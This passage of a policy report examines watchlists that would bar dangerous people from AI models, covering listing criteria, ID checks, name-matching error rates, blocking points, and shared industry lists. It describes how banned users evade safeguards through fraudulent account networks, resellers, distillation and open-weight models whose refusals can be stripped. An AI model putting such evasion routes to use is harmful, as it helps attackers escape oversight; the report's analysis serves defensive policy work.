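- Evidence: the list-keeper must see the court's judgment, the reasons for the designation or the original chats. If it relies on chats, two reviewers from outside the company must find clear and convincing evidence that the person meant to cause harm, which means that this is much more likely than not. They also need evidence of who was using the account, beyond the name on it.
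- Severity: the person must have tried to kill or seriously injure people, or to disable services on which lives depend. Fake news, plagiarism, copying a model and insulting a chatbot do not count.
- Expiry: an entry based on chats lasts two years. One based on a conviction ends five years after release from prison, and one based on a designation ends when the designation does. The list-keeper can renew an entry only on new evidence.

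Suppose a man went to prison for trying to make ricin to poison a colleague. He came out three years ago and now wants help with a bookkeeping course. The rule would keep him on the list for another two years. It is reasonable to refuse him help with toxins, but refusing to explain bookkeeping protects nobody. The rule should let providers block only the capabilities that relate to his crime.

Suppose a 17-year-old spends weeks asking a chatbot to write scenes about a school shooting. She mentions no real school, date or weapon, and says she is writing a novel. The reviewers would not find clear and convincing evidence of intent, so she would stay off the list. That is the right result unless she is lying, in which case the rule has failed much as OpenAI's threshold did in 2025. A lower standard would put her on the list, but it would also put many real novelists there. Having someone talk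 to her might be better, and would not require a list.

The third case is a virologist at a state laboratory who uses a false identity to get a model's help in making a bird flu virus spread between mammals. The virologist says the work is for a vaccine, which may well be true. The rule would not list this person either, because nothing shows an intent to harm. Yet an accident in that laboratory could kill far more people than the poisoner could. Adding recklessness as a ground for listing might catch the virologist, but then the list-keeper would have to judge whether the research was safe and worth doing. It would need to know about the laboratory, its safety record and who was paying for the work.

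## Matching listed names to real users

A watchlist contains people's names, but an AI provider deals with accounts. Suppose the man who went to prison for making ricin is on the list with his full name and date of birth. If he opens a chatbot account as "Sam" with a new email address, the provider has nothing to compare with his entry. It has to find out who he is, then decide whether he is the person on the list or someone else with the same name. Either step can fail, and on a service with a billion users even a tiny error rate affects many people.

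### Tying an account to a person

The easiest things to ask for are a phone number and a bank card. A provider can text a code to the number to confirm that the user controls that phone, but this doesn't show who the user is. Many countries make phone companies register whoever buys a SIM card, but an AI provider usually cannot see the register. A card payment shows only that the user had the card's details. The bank knows its customer, but the person paying could be a relative, an employee or a thief. These checks intrude fairly little on users' privacy, although they let the provider link private conversations to a number that many other companies hold. They shut out people who have no phone or card of their own, and a provider has no payment data for users of a free service.

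A government ID with a live selfie proves more. The user photographs the document, and software reads the name and date of birth and checks that the document looks genuine. The user also takes a selfie, perhaps turning or blinking to show that they are physically present, and the software compares their face with the portrait on the document. A pass means that someone with that face held a document in that name on that day, but it does not show who uses the account afterwards.

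Users lose much more privacy this way, because someone has to hold a copy of their passport and often a numerical description of their face. If that data leaks, they can't change their face as they could a password. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona, which verifies Anthropic's users, collects these facial descriptions, which count as biometric data. The Washington news outlet Roll Call reports that NetChoice, which represents technology companies, warned that stores of identity data would become "honeypots" for criminals.

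This method also excludes anyone without a current photo ID. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse photocopies and digital driving licences, so someone with a valid licence on their phone may still need a passport.

A provider could also compare each user's face with photographs of everyone on the list. This could catch a listed person who has a genuine passport in another name, whom an ordinary selfie check would miss. However, it requires scanning every user's face to find a few suspects, and it works only if the list-keeper has their photographs. It could also shut out people who look like someone on the list, including relatives. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, comparing one user with 10,000 listed faces would give about a 1% chance of a false match. A service with 1.2 billion users would then wrongly flag about 12 million of them.

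### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Neither company verifies everyone. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* gives the rules, as of November 2026, for customers who want certain products, features or models. They may need an original, physical ID from a supported country, with their full name, date of birth and portrait, and OpenAI may also ask for a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Businesses may have to provide registration numbers and official documents, and go through "compliance or risk screening". That could include a check against sanctions lists, but OpenAI does not specify. The company also asks some users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services at all, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

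A customer who fails the first kind of check keeps the access they already had. That is reasonable when the failure may be due to a blurred photograph, but it means the check protects only the extra features. If OpenAI learned from this check that a customer was on a watchlist, it would need a separate rule for closing the account.

Anthropic began asking some users for ID in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. Users need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

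Anthropic promises to use this data only to confirm who people are, and to share it only with its fraud-prevention partners or when the law requires it. Telling other companies which verified users it had refused would probably break that promise, though cryptographic methods can compare lists without revealing the names on them.

A provider learns far less from an age check than from an identity check, though the two may look much the same to a user. When Anthropic suspects that someone is under 18, it offers them a check by another company, Yoti, which can estimate their age from a selfie. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Yoti then deletes the data and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. OpenAI predicts users' ages from signs such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. Adults mistaken for minors can correct the error with an ID and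 a selfie, but OpenAI learns only that they are adults, according to Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026). This is good for privacy but leaves the provider without a name to compare with a watchlist.

Business accounts leave another gap. Huxiu points out that Anthropic's consumer rules do not cover these accounts, so Anthropic may know which company is paying but not which employee is using the account.

### The complaints from Russian passport holders

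In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they verified their identity with Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a country Anthropic supports, who used Claude for work and personal projects. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban and gave no explanation. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. One of them published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team, that cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations but did not identify any.

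Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the cause. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that it was, and noted that nobody had established whether the letter was authentic. Meduza also reports that some people with Chinese passports had passed the checks, although Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China either.

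Another possible explanation is that an automated system had trouble distinguishing an emigrant who sometimes visits Moscow from someone who lives there and uses a VPN. Users in Russia had been reporting bans since 1 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), and some of those who lost access that month had used VPNs to hide their location.

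Anthropic's written rules depend on facts that a passport does not prove. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that they exclude:

- people who are physically in an unsupported country;
- companies registered there, and their employees anywhere in the world;
- companies in which people or organisations from those countries have a controlling stake.

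Citizenship is not among these grounds, although a US order in June 2026 made it one for two Anthropic models. A Russian passport shows the holder's citizenship but not where they live or who employs them. A provider that treated the passport as a substitute for those facts would refuse emigrants, including people who left because they opposed the government, and might accept an employee of a Russian state company who showed a second passport.

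OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries. In a post titled *Organization Verification Policy* on its forum, a user asked whether a Russian ID makes someone ineligible wherever they live.

### The GUARD Act

A US law could soon require more companies to check their users, but mainly for age. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill to protect children from chatbots, would originally have required everyone who used a chatbot to open an account and prove their age. The Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill. The version it reported on 11 May 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), applies these rules only to AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The rules would mostly not cover an ordinary assistant that helps with code or homework.

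The committee's vote on 30 April was unanimous, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The full Senate does not seem to have voted on the bill since. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee has advanced four rival child-safety proposals, some of them covering chatbots, which conflict with a package that the House has passed.

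Even if it became law, the GUARD Act would do little to support a watchlist. Companies could check a user's age through a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system without seeing an ID. They would have to collect as little data as possible, keep it no longer than necessary and share it with nobody. These protections would reduce the risk NetChoice described, but would also prevent companies from reusing the data for a shared list.

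### Why names are hard to compare

After verifying a user's name, a provider still has to compare it with the list. Many names have several spellings in Latin letters. Written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so the same man may be Mohammed in his passport and Muhammad on a sanctions list. The same Chinese surname can be spelled Chen, from Mandarin, or Chan, from Cantonese. Some people also change their names when they marry, and some who have two surnames use only one.

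Ordinary identity checks already have trouble matching names to users. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported an "Identity Mismatch" and locked the verification page. The developer then changed the account name to match the English spelling in a passport, but could not try again.

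Software can allow for different spellings by counting the letter changes needed to turn one name into another. Mohammed becomes Muhammad with two changes, but Maria becomes Mario with only one. If the software accepted a single change, it would fail to match two spellings of the same man's name and would wrongly match two people with different names. Better programs also take into account how a name sounds and which language it comes from, but someone still has to decide how close a match must be. A loose setting catches more listed people but flags more innocent ones, while a strict setting flags fewer innocent people but could let a listed person escape by choosing an unusual spelling.

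A birth date helps distinguish people who really have the same name, which better spelling rules cannot do. Suppose 300,000 people share a name and their births are spread evenly over 60 years. An exact birth date would narrow them down to about 14, but a birth year alone would leave 5,000. The people on a watchlist are often those officials know least about, so an entry may give only an approximate birth year or no date at all. Some entries may contain only an online handle such as "JackPoterz", which no passport check would match.

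### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check with TransUnion, one of the three large US credit agencies. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on the US Treasury's sanctions list, which includes terrorists and drug traffickers. A salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

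Ramirez was not on the list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, without using birth dates or anything else to rule people out. It had already made the same mistake with Sandra Cortez, whom it linked to a listed Colombian woman about 27 years younger, although comparing their birth dates would have cleared her. An appeals court upheld a verdict against the company in that case in 2010.

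Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, whose files carried such an alert during a seven-month period in 2011. A jury awarded each of them about $7,337, or more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of them could not sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders and other businesses, and the court found that these people had suffered real harm. TransUnion had not passed on the false alerts about the other 6,332 during that period.

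These numbers show that a crude name check can flag thousands of people in a few months, but they do not give an error rate, because the lawsuit covered only people who had asked to see their files. The salesman treated a possible match as a confirmed one. He had no good way to investigate it, and dealing with a sanctioned person can bring heavy penalties. An AI company's staff would probably be just as cautious if the penalties were as one-sided.

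### How many matches would be wrong

Even a much better check would mostly flag innocent people if few users were on the list. Suppose a provider checks *N* users, of whom *L* really are listed. The check catches a fraction *d* of the listed users and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else. Then:

*share of flags that are right = (d × L) ÷ (d × L + f × (N − L))*

Nobody seems to have published real figures for an AI watchlist, so the inputs below are illustrative, with the check assumed to catch 90% of listed users.

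| Service | Users | Listed users | False-match rate | True matches | False matches | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.2 billion | 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | About 1.2 million | 0.7% |
| General | 1.2 billion | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 9,000 | About 1,200 | 88% |
| Restricted | 1 million | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| Restricted | 1 million | 100 | 1 in a million | 90 | About 1 | 99% |

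The general service has about 120,000 unlisted users for every listed one, so with a false-match rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the people it flagged would not be on the watchlist. For even half of the flags to be right, the rate would have to fall to about one in 133,000, or one in 11,000 for the restricted service.

A provider could reduce false matches by requiring two checks to match, for example by comparing faces whenever a name matched. If each check wrongly matched one stranger in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly match only one stranger in a million. Requiring both would also let more listed people through, because two such checks that each caught 90% of them would together catch 81%. The errors would not be fully independent, however, because people with the same name often have the same ethnic background and may be related, and face-matching software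 is more likely to confuse people who look alike.

The 90% figure is probably also too optimistic. It might be realistic for people who use their own documents, but someone who borrows a friend's account will pass however good the matching is. The listed people who most want access have the strongest reason to avoid the check, so the errors fall mainly on people who have nothing to hide.

### Where to apply the list

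These figures are a reason to check people only when they ask for a dangerous capability, as in one version of Shah and colleagues' scheme. On the general service, a provider would have to identify 1.2 billion people to find 9,000 true matches, or about 133,000 people per match. On the restricted service, it would have to identify about 11,000 people per match.

The smaller service does better only because listed people make up a larger share of its users, one in 10,000 instead of one in 120,000. That larger share is an assumption, though a plausible one if people who want to cause harm seek out the capabilities that would help them. If the million users were a random sample of the 1.2 billion, only about eight of them would be on the list, and fewer than 1% of flags would again be correct.

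Even then, the provider would have far fewer mistakes to handle. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, the general service with a 0.1% false-match rate would need about 200,000 hours of review, or roughly 100 people working full-time for a year. The restricted service would need about 180 hours. Its staff could examine every match before refusing anyone, and ask the applicant for a birth date or an additional document when a match was uncertain.

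The disadvantage is that listed people could still use the general model, and GAO's testers got help with attack plans from ordinary public chatbots. A narrow list therefore relies on the provider to keep dangerous capabilities out of the general service. This may be harder with AGI, which might help with a weapon using the same skills it uses for harmless chemistry or engineering. If the provider cannot separate dangerous capabilities from harmless ones, it will have to either check every user or let listed people use much of what it wanted to keep from them.

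## Blocking access and where the block fails

Once a provider matches a user to an entry on the list, it can close the account immediately. Keeping the person out is harder, because they may return under another name, buy access from someone else or switch to a model that no provider controls.

### Places to refuse someone

Users get access to AI models through several kinds of company. Each could turn away a listed person, but they know very different things about their customers.

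| Point of refusal | Who can refuse | What they know | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | The AI provider | Contact details, perhaps a payment card or ID, and the chats themselves | The same person opening another account |
| Developer interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model | The AI provider | The paying customer and the requests | Who is using the customer's software |
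| App or reseller | The business that built the app or sells on the access | Its own users, sometimes only by a username | Almost everything, if it doesn't check |
| Cloud computing | The company that rents out the chips | The paying customer, and how many chips they use for how long | What the customer is running |
| Advanced chips | Chip sellers, and governments that license exports | The buyer | Who uses the chips after the sale |

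Blocking is most precise at the consumer account, where the provider can exclude one person without affecting anyone else. Chip controls are the least precise. They can slow down a state or a large company, but they do little to stop a lone attacker, who doesn't need to buy a data centre.

The watchlist is harder to apply to people who use a model through an app or reseller. A provider could require businesses that build on its model to check their users against the watchlist, and could cut off businesses that refuse. It would be more reasonable to require this only for apps that offer dangerous capabilities, because requiring it for every app would force a two-person company with a recipe app to ask its users for passports.

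### Checks on computing power

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require cloud companies to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a leading model. The government would set the threshold, measured in total calculations. In 2023 they suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold.

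A customer approaching the threshold would give the cloud company its registration papers and the names of its directors. It would also have to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it, and explain broadly what the computing power was for. The cloud company would check these details against official registers and keep a record.

The cloud company would then report high-risk customers to a new unit in the US Department of Commerce. The warning signs could include:

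- a place on the Treasury's sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations subject to US export restrictions;
- strong links to a country of concern;
- money from an unclear source;
- a request for much more computing power than the best current models need.

None of this would require the cloud company to read a customer's data, because it already counts the hours each chip runs for billing. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

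The government could also order a cloud company to suspend or stop serving a customer who broke the rules. Egan and Heim consider this a major advantage over controlling chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while the government cannot recall a chip or decide who uses it once it has left the country.

Some customers will probably split large projects into pieces below the threshold, as bank customers split their deposits, or hide behind shell companies. Cloud companies might also neglect the checks. US banks largely ignored their duty to report large transactions until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 and reporting rose sharply.

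The larger problem for a watchlist is that the scheme covers only training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that one long run of a simulated cyberattack with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost about $46. That is roughly a millionth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. A threshold designed to catch the developers of leading models would not detect spending that small.

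A separate US plan would have covered smaller customers. In 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who was opening accounts, to counter hackers. Egan and Heim proposed combining this plan with their own, with light checks for all customers and thorough checks for those above the threshold.

The department published a draft rule in January 2024. It covered only foreign customers, and it would also have made cloud companies report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing it. Trump then revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting requirement, and no final rule seems to have followed.

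### Ways back in

The simplest way around a ban is to open a new account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Identity checks make this harder, but they do not stop someone from using a borrowed or stolen account.

A listed person can also buy access from a reseller. Some resellers are legitimate businesses and others break the provider's rules, but either way the provider may see only the reseller's account. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that sell altered models and AI-powered hacking services. Someone who hires such a service doesn't need to use a model personally.

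Finally, some providers may refuse to apply the list, and a company outside the scheme could gain customers by ignoring it. Egan and Heim have a similar worry that strict US checks on cloud computing could drive customers to countries with looser rules. They suggest that the US try diplomacy first, but that it could ultimately enforce cooperation by withholding chips.

The best public figures on evasion come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to distill Claude, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, but the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with it, or roughly 700 per account. MiniMax alone was responsible for more than 13 million. When Anthropic released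 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Such companies get access through commercial resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it with another. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the traffic went through other companies' cloud platforms, so Anthropic's sign-up page was only one of several ways to get access.

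These campaigns show that a well-funded organisation can survive thousands of bans, but they are weaker evidence about individuals. Someone planning a poisoning lacks an AI company's staff and money but might need only a few dozen answers. Anthropic recognised the campaigns partly because coordinated accounts were sending tens of thousands of similar requests. A listed person who bought a little access from the same reseller would leave no such pattern.

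Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, so a provider may be able to identify a listed user later even if it missed them at sign-up.

Real attackers now use some of the same routes. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI was making attacks faster and cheaper, largely because hacking software was widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A watchlist applied by the main closed providers would not stop attackers from using open models, and it would affect resellers' customers only if a provider could identify them.

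The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. For this kind of attack, updating software and protecting passwords would probably help more than trying to list the attackers. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each route, or whether any of them would have been on a watchlist.

### How far behind open-weight models are

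A ban cannot stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own hardware. The model still has the refusals its developer trained into it, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often remove them easily.

The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a laptop has, so most people would rent hardware or use a company that hosts the model. Those companies could also check customers against a watchlist. But any number of companies, in any country, can offer the same model, and an organisation with enough money can buy its own hardware.

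Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how long each open-weight model came out after the first public closed model with at least the same score on a general index. Most of the leading open-weight releases he lists since 2024 were two to six months behind. The best open-weight model in early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

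By 3 December Raschka put the same Kimi model 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The figure of 64 days is more useful for a watchlist, because someone whom Anthropic refused on the day Fable 5.1 reached that score would have waited that long for an open-weight model that did as well overall. The 93-day figure measures how much recent progress that person was still missing in December.

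Other general measures give somewhat longer delays. The research group Epoch AI found that the delay averaged four months over the period from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a delay of about 4.4 months. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the delay would shrink if both trends continued.

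The gap in hacking ability seems larger. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. It also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these longer tests as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Open-weight models from 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

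AISI regards the longer tests as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them and no one was actively defending the networks. It also made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest closed American models at hacking.

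Its successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the two results don't show whether the gap has grown since the summer.

Even a model that is months behind can be good enough for serious work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A criminal who can get those results from GLM-5.3 has little need for a closed model, even one that might do better.

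A watchlist therefore only delays access to a given capability. By these measurements the delay is usually two to seven months, though the figures for hacking may not apply to biology.

### What a delay is worth

The usual reply is that a few months can make a difference if defenders use them. AISI calls the gap preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Preparation can start even earlier if a company gives defenders access before releasing a model to the public.

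There are signs that this is happening. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. When a capable open-weight model arrives, attackers who were refused access to other models will not be able to use it to exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed.

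But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 worked out the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, thinks AI will favour attackers for now. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Attackers don't mind if an AI system breaks things, but a hospital can't let one experiment on equipment that patients depend on.

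Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence developed against one attack can stop millions of others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

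The value of a delay also depends on whether an attacker needs to be ahead of the defenders or only needs a certain level of ability. Hacking is partly a race. If defenders always have a model that is six months better, they may keep finding flaws first, and the delay stays useful as long as the gap lasts. But once a model is good enough to help someone make a pathogen, a better model elsewhere does not by itself make the pathogen less dangerous. The delay would help only if people used it to build defences such as vaccines or better screening of DNA orders, and a few months is not long for that.

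A second reply is that companies might never release the weights of an AGI or ASI. A developer that far ahead would have strong commercial reasons to keep the weights private, and governments might forbid their release. People on the watchlist would then have only much worse substitutes, and the list could deny them access for years.

Developers could keep model weights closed, but current policy doesn't guarantee that they will. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against one, while a major US developer resumed releasing them. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks leaves out open models. One developer's restraint would also do little to block access if a rival caught up and published its own model.

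Distillation could help a rival do so. Moonshot, which accounted for more than 3.4 million of the exchanges Anthropic uncovered, makes the Kimi models, including the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of such companies depends significantly on what they take from American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, and it does not show how much Moonshot's models gained. If Anthropic is right, failing to block a few companies shortens the delay for everyone else on the list. Keeping out organisations that copy models may then be more valuable than keeping out most individuals.

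### How much risk the block could remove

A listed person stays without dangerous help only if every part of the system works. A rough estimate multiplies four shares:

*risk removed = share of would-be attackers already listed × share of those matched × share who cannot get back in × share for whom no substitute would do.*

Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step. The substitutes include open-weight models, providers outside the scheme and older sources such as textbooks. Nobody seems to have measured any of these shares for AI, so the figures here are assumptions.

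Suppose 1,000 people want to use AI in an attack, and 30% of them are already on the list. That leaves 300 whom the list could affect. If providers match 80% of those, they refuse 240. If half of the 240 cannot get back in, 120 stay out, and if no substitute would do for half of those, the list stops 60 people from getting the help they want:

*0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.*

The other 940 are unaffected, mostly because they were never on the list. A perfect matching system would raise the share stopped only to 7.5%. Ending ban evasion would raise it to 12%, and so would removing every substitute. Listing every would-be attacker would raise it to 20%, so in this example who is on the list matters most.

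The answer changes with the assumptions. In any such product, the smallest share offers the most room for improvement.

| Situation | Listed | Matched | Cannot get back in | No substitute | Risk removed | If the smallest share rose to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | **0.3** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 20% |
| Providers rarely check identity | 0.3 | **0.1** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75% | 7.5% |
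| Well-funded organisations that officials already know | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.1** | 0.5 | 3.6% | 36% |
| A good open-weight substitute exists | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.1** | 1.2% | 12% |
| A closed AGI with no close rival | **0.3** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.8% | 36% |

If a good open-weight substitute exists, even perfect listing, matching and blocking could remove only 10% of the risk. A government would then do better to spend its money on defences than on a longer list. A watchlist could remove much more of the risk from a closed AGI, but 70% of the attackers would still be unlisted.

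The formula treats all attackers as equally dangerous. If the people on the list could do more harm than the unknown ones, as an established terrorist group probably could, the list would remove more than 6% of the risk. But the most dangerous people may also be the best at getting back in, which would lower the figure. The formula also leaves out anyone the police catch because a provider reported a match.

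The share of attackers with no good substitute for a closed model also falls over time. Suppose that share is 90% for the first six months after a new model's release, then drops to 10% when an open-weight model arrives. With the other shares as in the starting example, the list removes 10.8% of the risk in the first half of the year and 1.2% in the second, an average of 6%.

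## Lists shared between AI companies

A person banned by one AI company can sign up with another, which usually won't know about the ban. Shared lists of banned users would make that harder. The largest US developers already exchange information about threats, but there is no public evidence that they exchange lists of users. Social networks and banks run shared lists, which have had problems that an AI list would probably face too.

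### What AI companies share now

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, with "potential threat actors" among the examples;
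- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The phrase "potential threat actors" comes closest to describing a watchlist, but the Forum defines a threat as an attack on a model, not an attack planned with a model's help. A spy trying to steal a model would clearly count as a threat actor, but someone asking a chatbot how to make ricin might count only if they tried to get around its safeguards.

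The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that by February 2026, members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions about biology and cybersecurity. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies. It says the exchange has made members' models safer, but not how many reports members sent or whether any company banned a user because of one.

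The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of the shared information. Two are building threat intelligence, including "threat actor profiling", and improving systems that detect misuse. A useful profile of a hacking group might well contain email addresses or account names, but the Forum has not said whether members exchange these. Refusing a customer is not one of the nine uses, though a company could presumably use a profile to find an account and then ban it under its own rules.

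Companies also warn each other about particular cases, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the people behind the Kenyan campaign. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* reports that 11 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, agreed to share signs of scams, such as fraudulent web addresses and patterns of impersonation.

The Forum keeps its agreement narrow on purpose, arguing that companies will stop sharing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. Its executive director told Congress in June 2026 that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum also has no Chinese developers as members, so even a complete list of its members' bans would leave DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models available to the people on it.

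### A proposal for sharing intelligence on terrorism

The most developed recent proposal for wider sharing focuses on terrorism. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate risk in their main safety frameworks. He suggests a dedicated channel modelled on information sharing and analysis centres, which companies in one industry use to pool reports of threats. A central team would collect reports from AI companies, online platforms and governments, check them and send its analysis back to them.

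The channel could be part of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that already runs a shared database of terrorist content. It would carry jailbreak patterns, ways of tracing AI-generated media and "model misuse signatures", which are signs that someone is using a model for terrorism.

Heath proposes signatures of behaviour, such as a series of questions that earlier attackers asked, rather than a list of users. A signature could catch a first-time attacker whom no watchlist would include, and it would work whatever name the attacker used. But it could miss an attacker who asked different questions, or flag a novelist or researcher who asked the same ones.

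Heath tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs an AI governance start-up, so he may benefit from more work of this kind. He acknowledges that some terrorism scholars think the risk is overstated and that terrorists are still mostly experimenting with AI. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a related idea, an AI threat fusion centre. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* reports her concern that intelligence agencies, technology companies and independent researchers each hold only part of the information.

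### Shared lists in other industries

Three existing systems show how companies could share more than general warnings. Lantern is a programme against online child sexual exploitation, GIFCT's database helps platforms find terrorist content, and Mastercard's MATCH lists businesses that banks have dropped.

| | Lantern | GIFCT database | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Web addresses, file fingerprints, keywords and account details | Fingerprints of images, videos and documents | Names and details of businesses and their owners |
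| Size | 983,602 signals shared in 2025 | About 2.3 million fingerprints of 408,000 items at the end of 2024 | No published total found |
| Who takes part | 31 companies at the end of 2025 | Some of GIFCT's members, of which there were 33 at the end of 2024 | Every bank that handles Mastercard payments for businesses |
| What a match requires | The company must investigate before acting | Each company decides | The bank must decide whether to investigate further |
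| Who can remove an entry | The company that added it | The company that added it | Mastercard, usually because the bank that added it reports a mistake |

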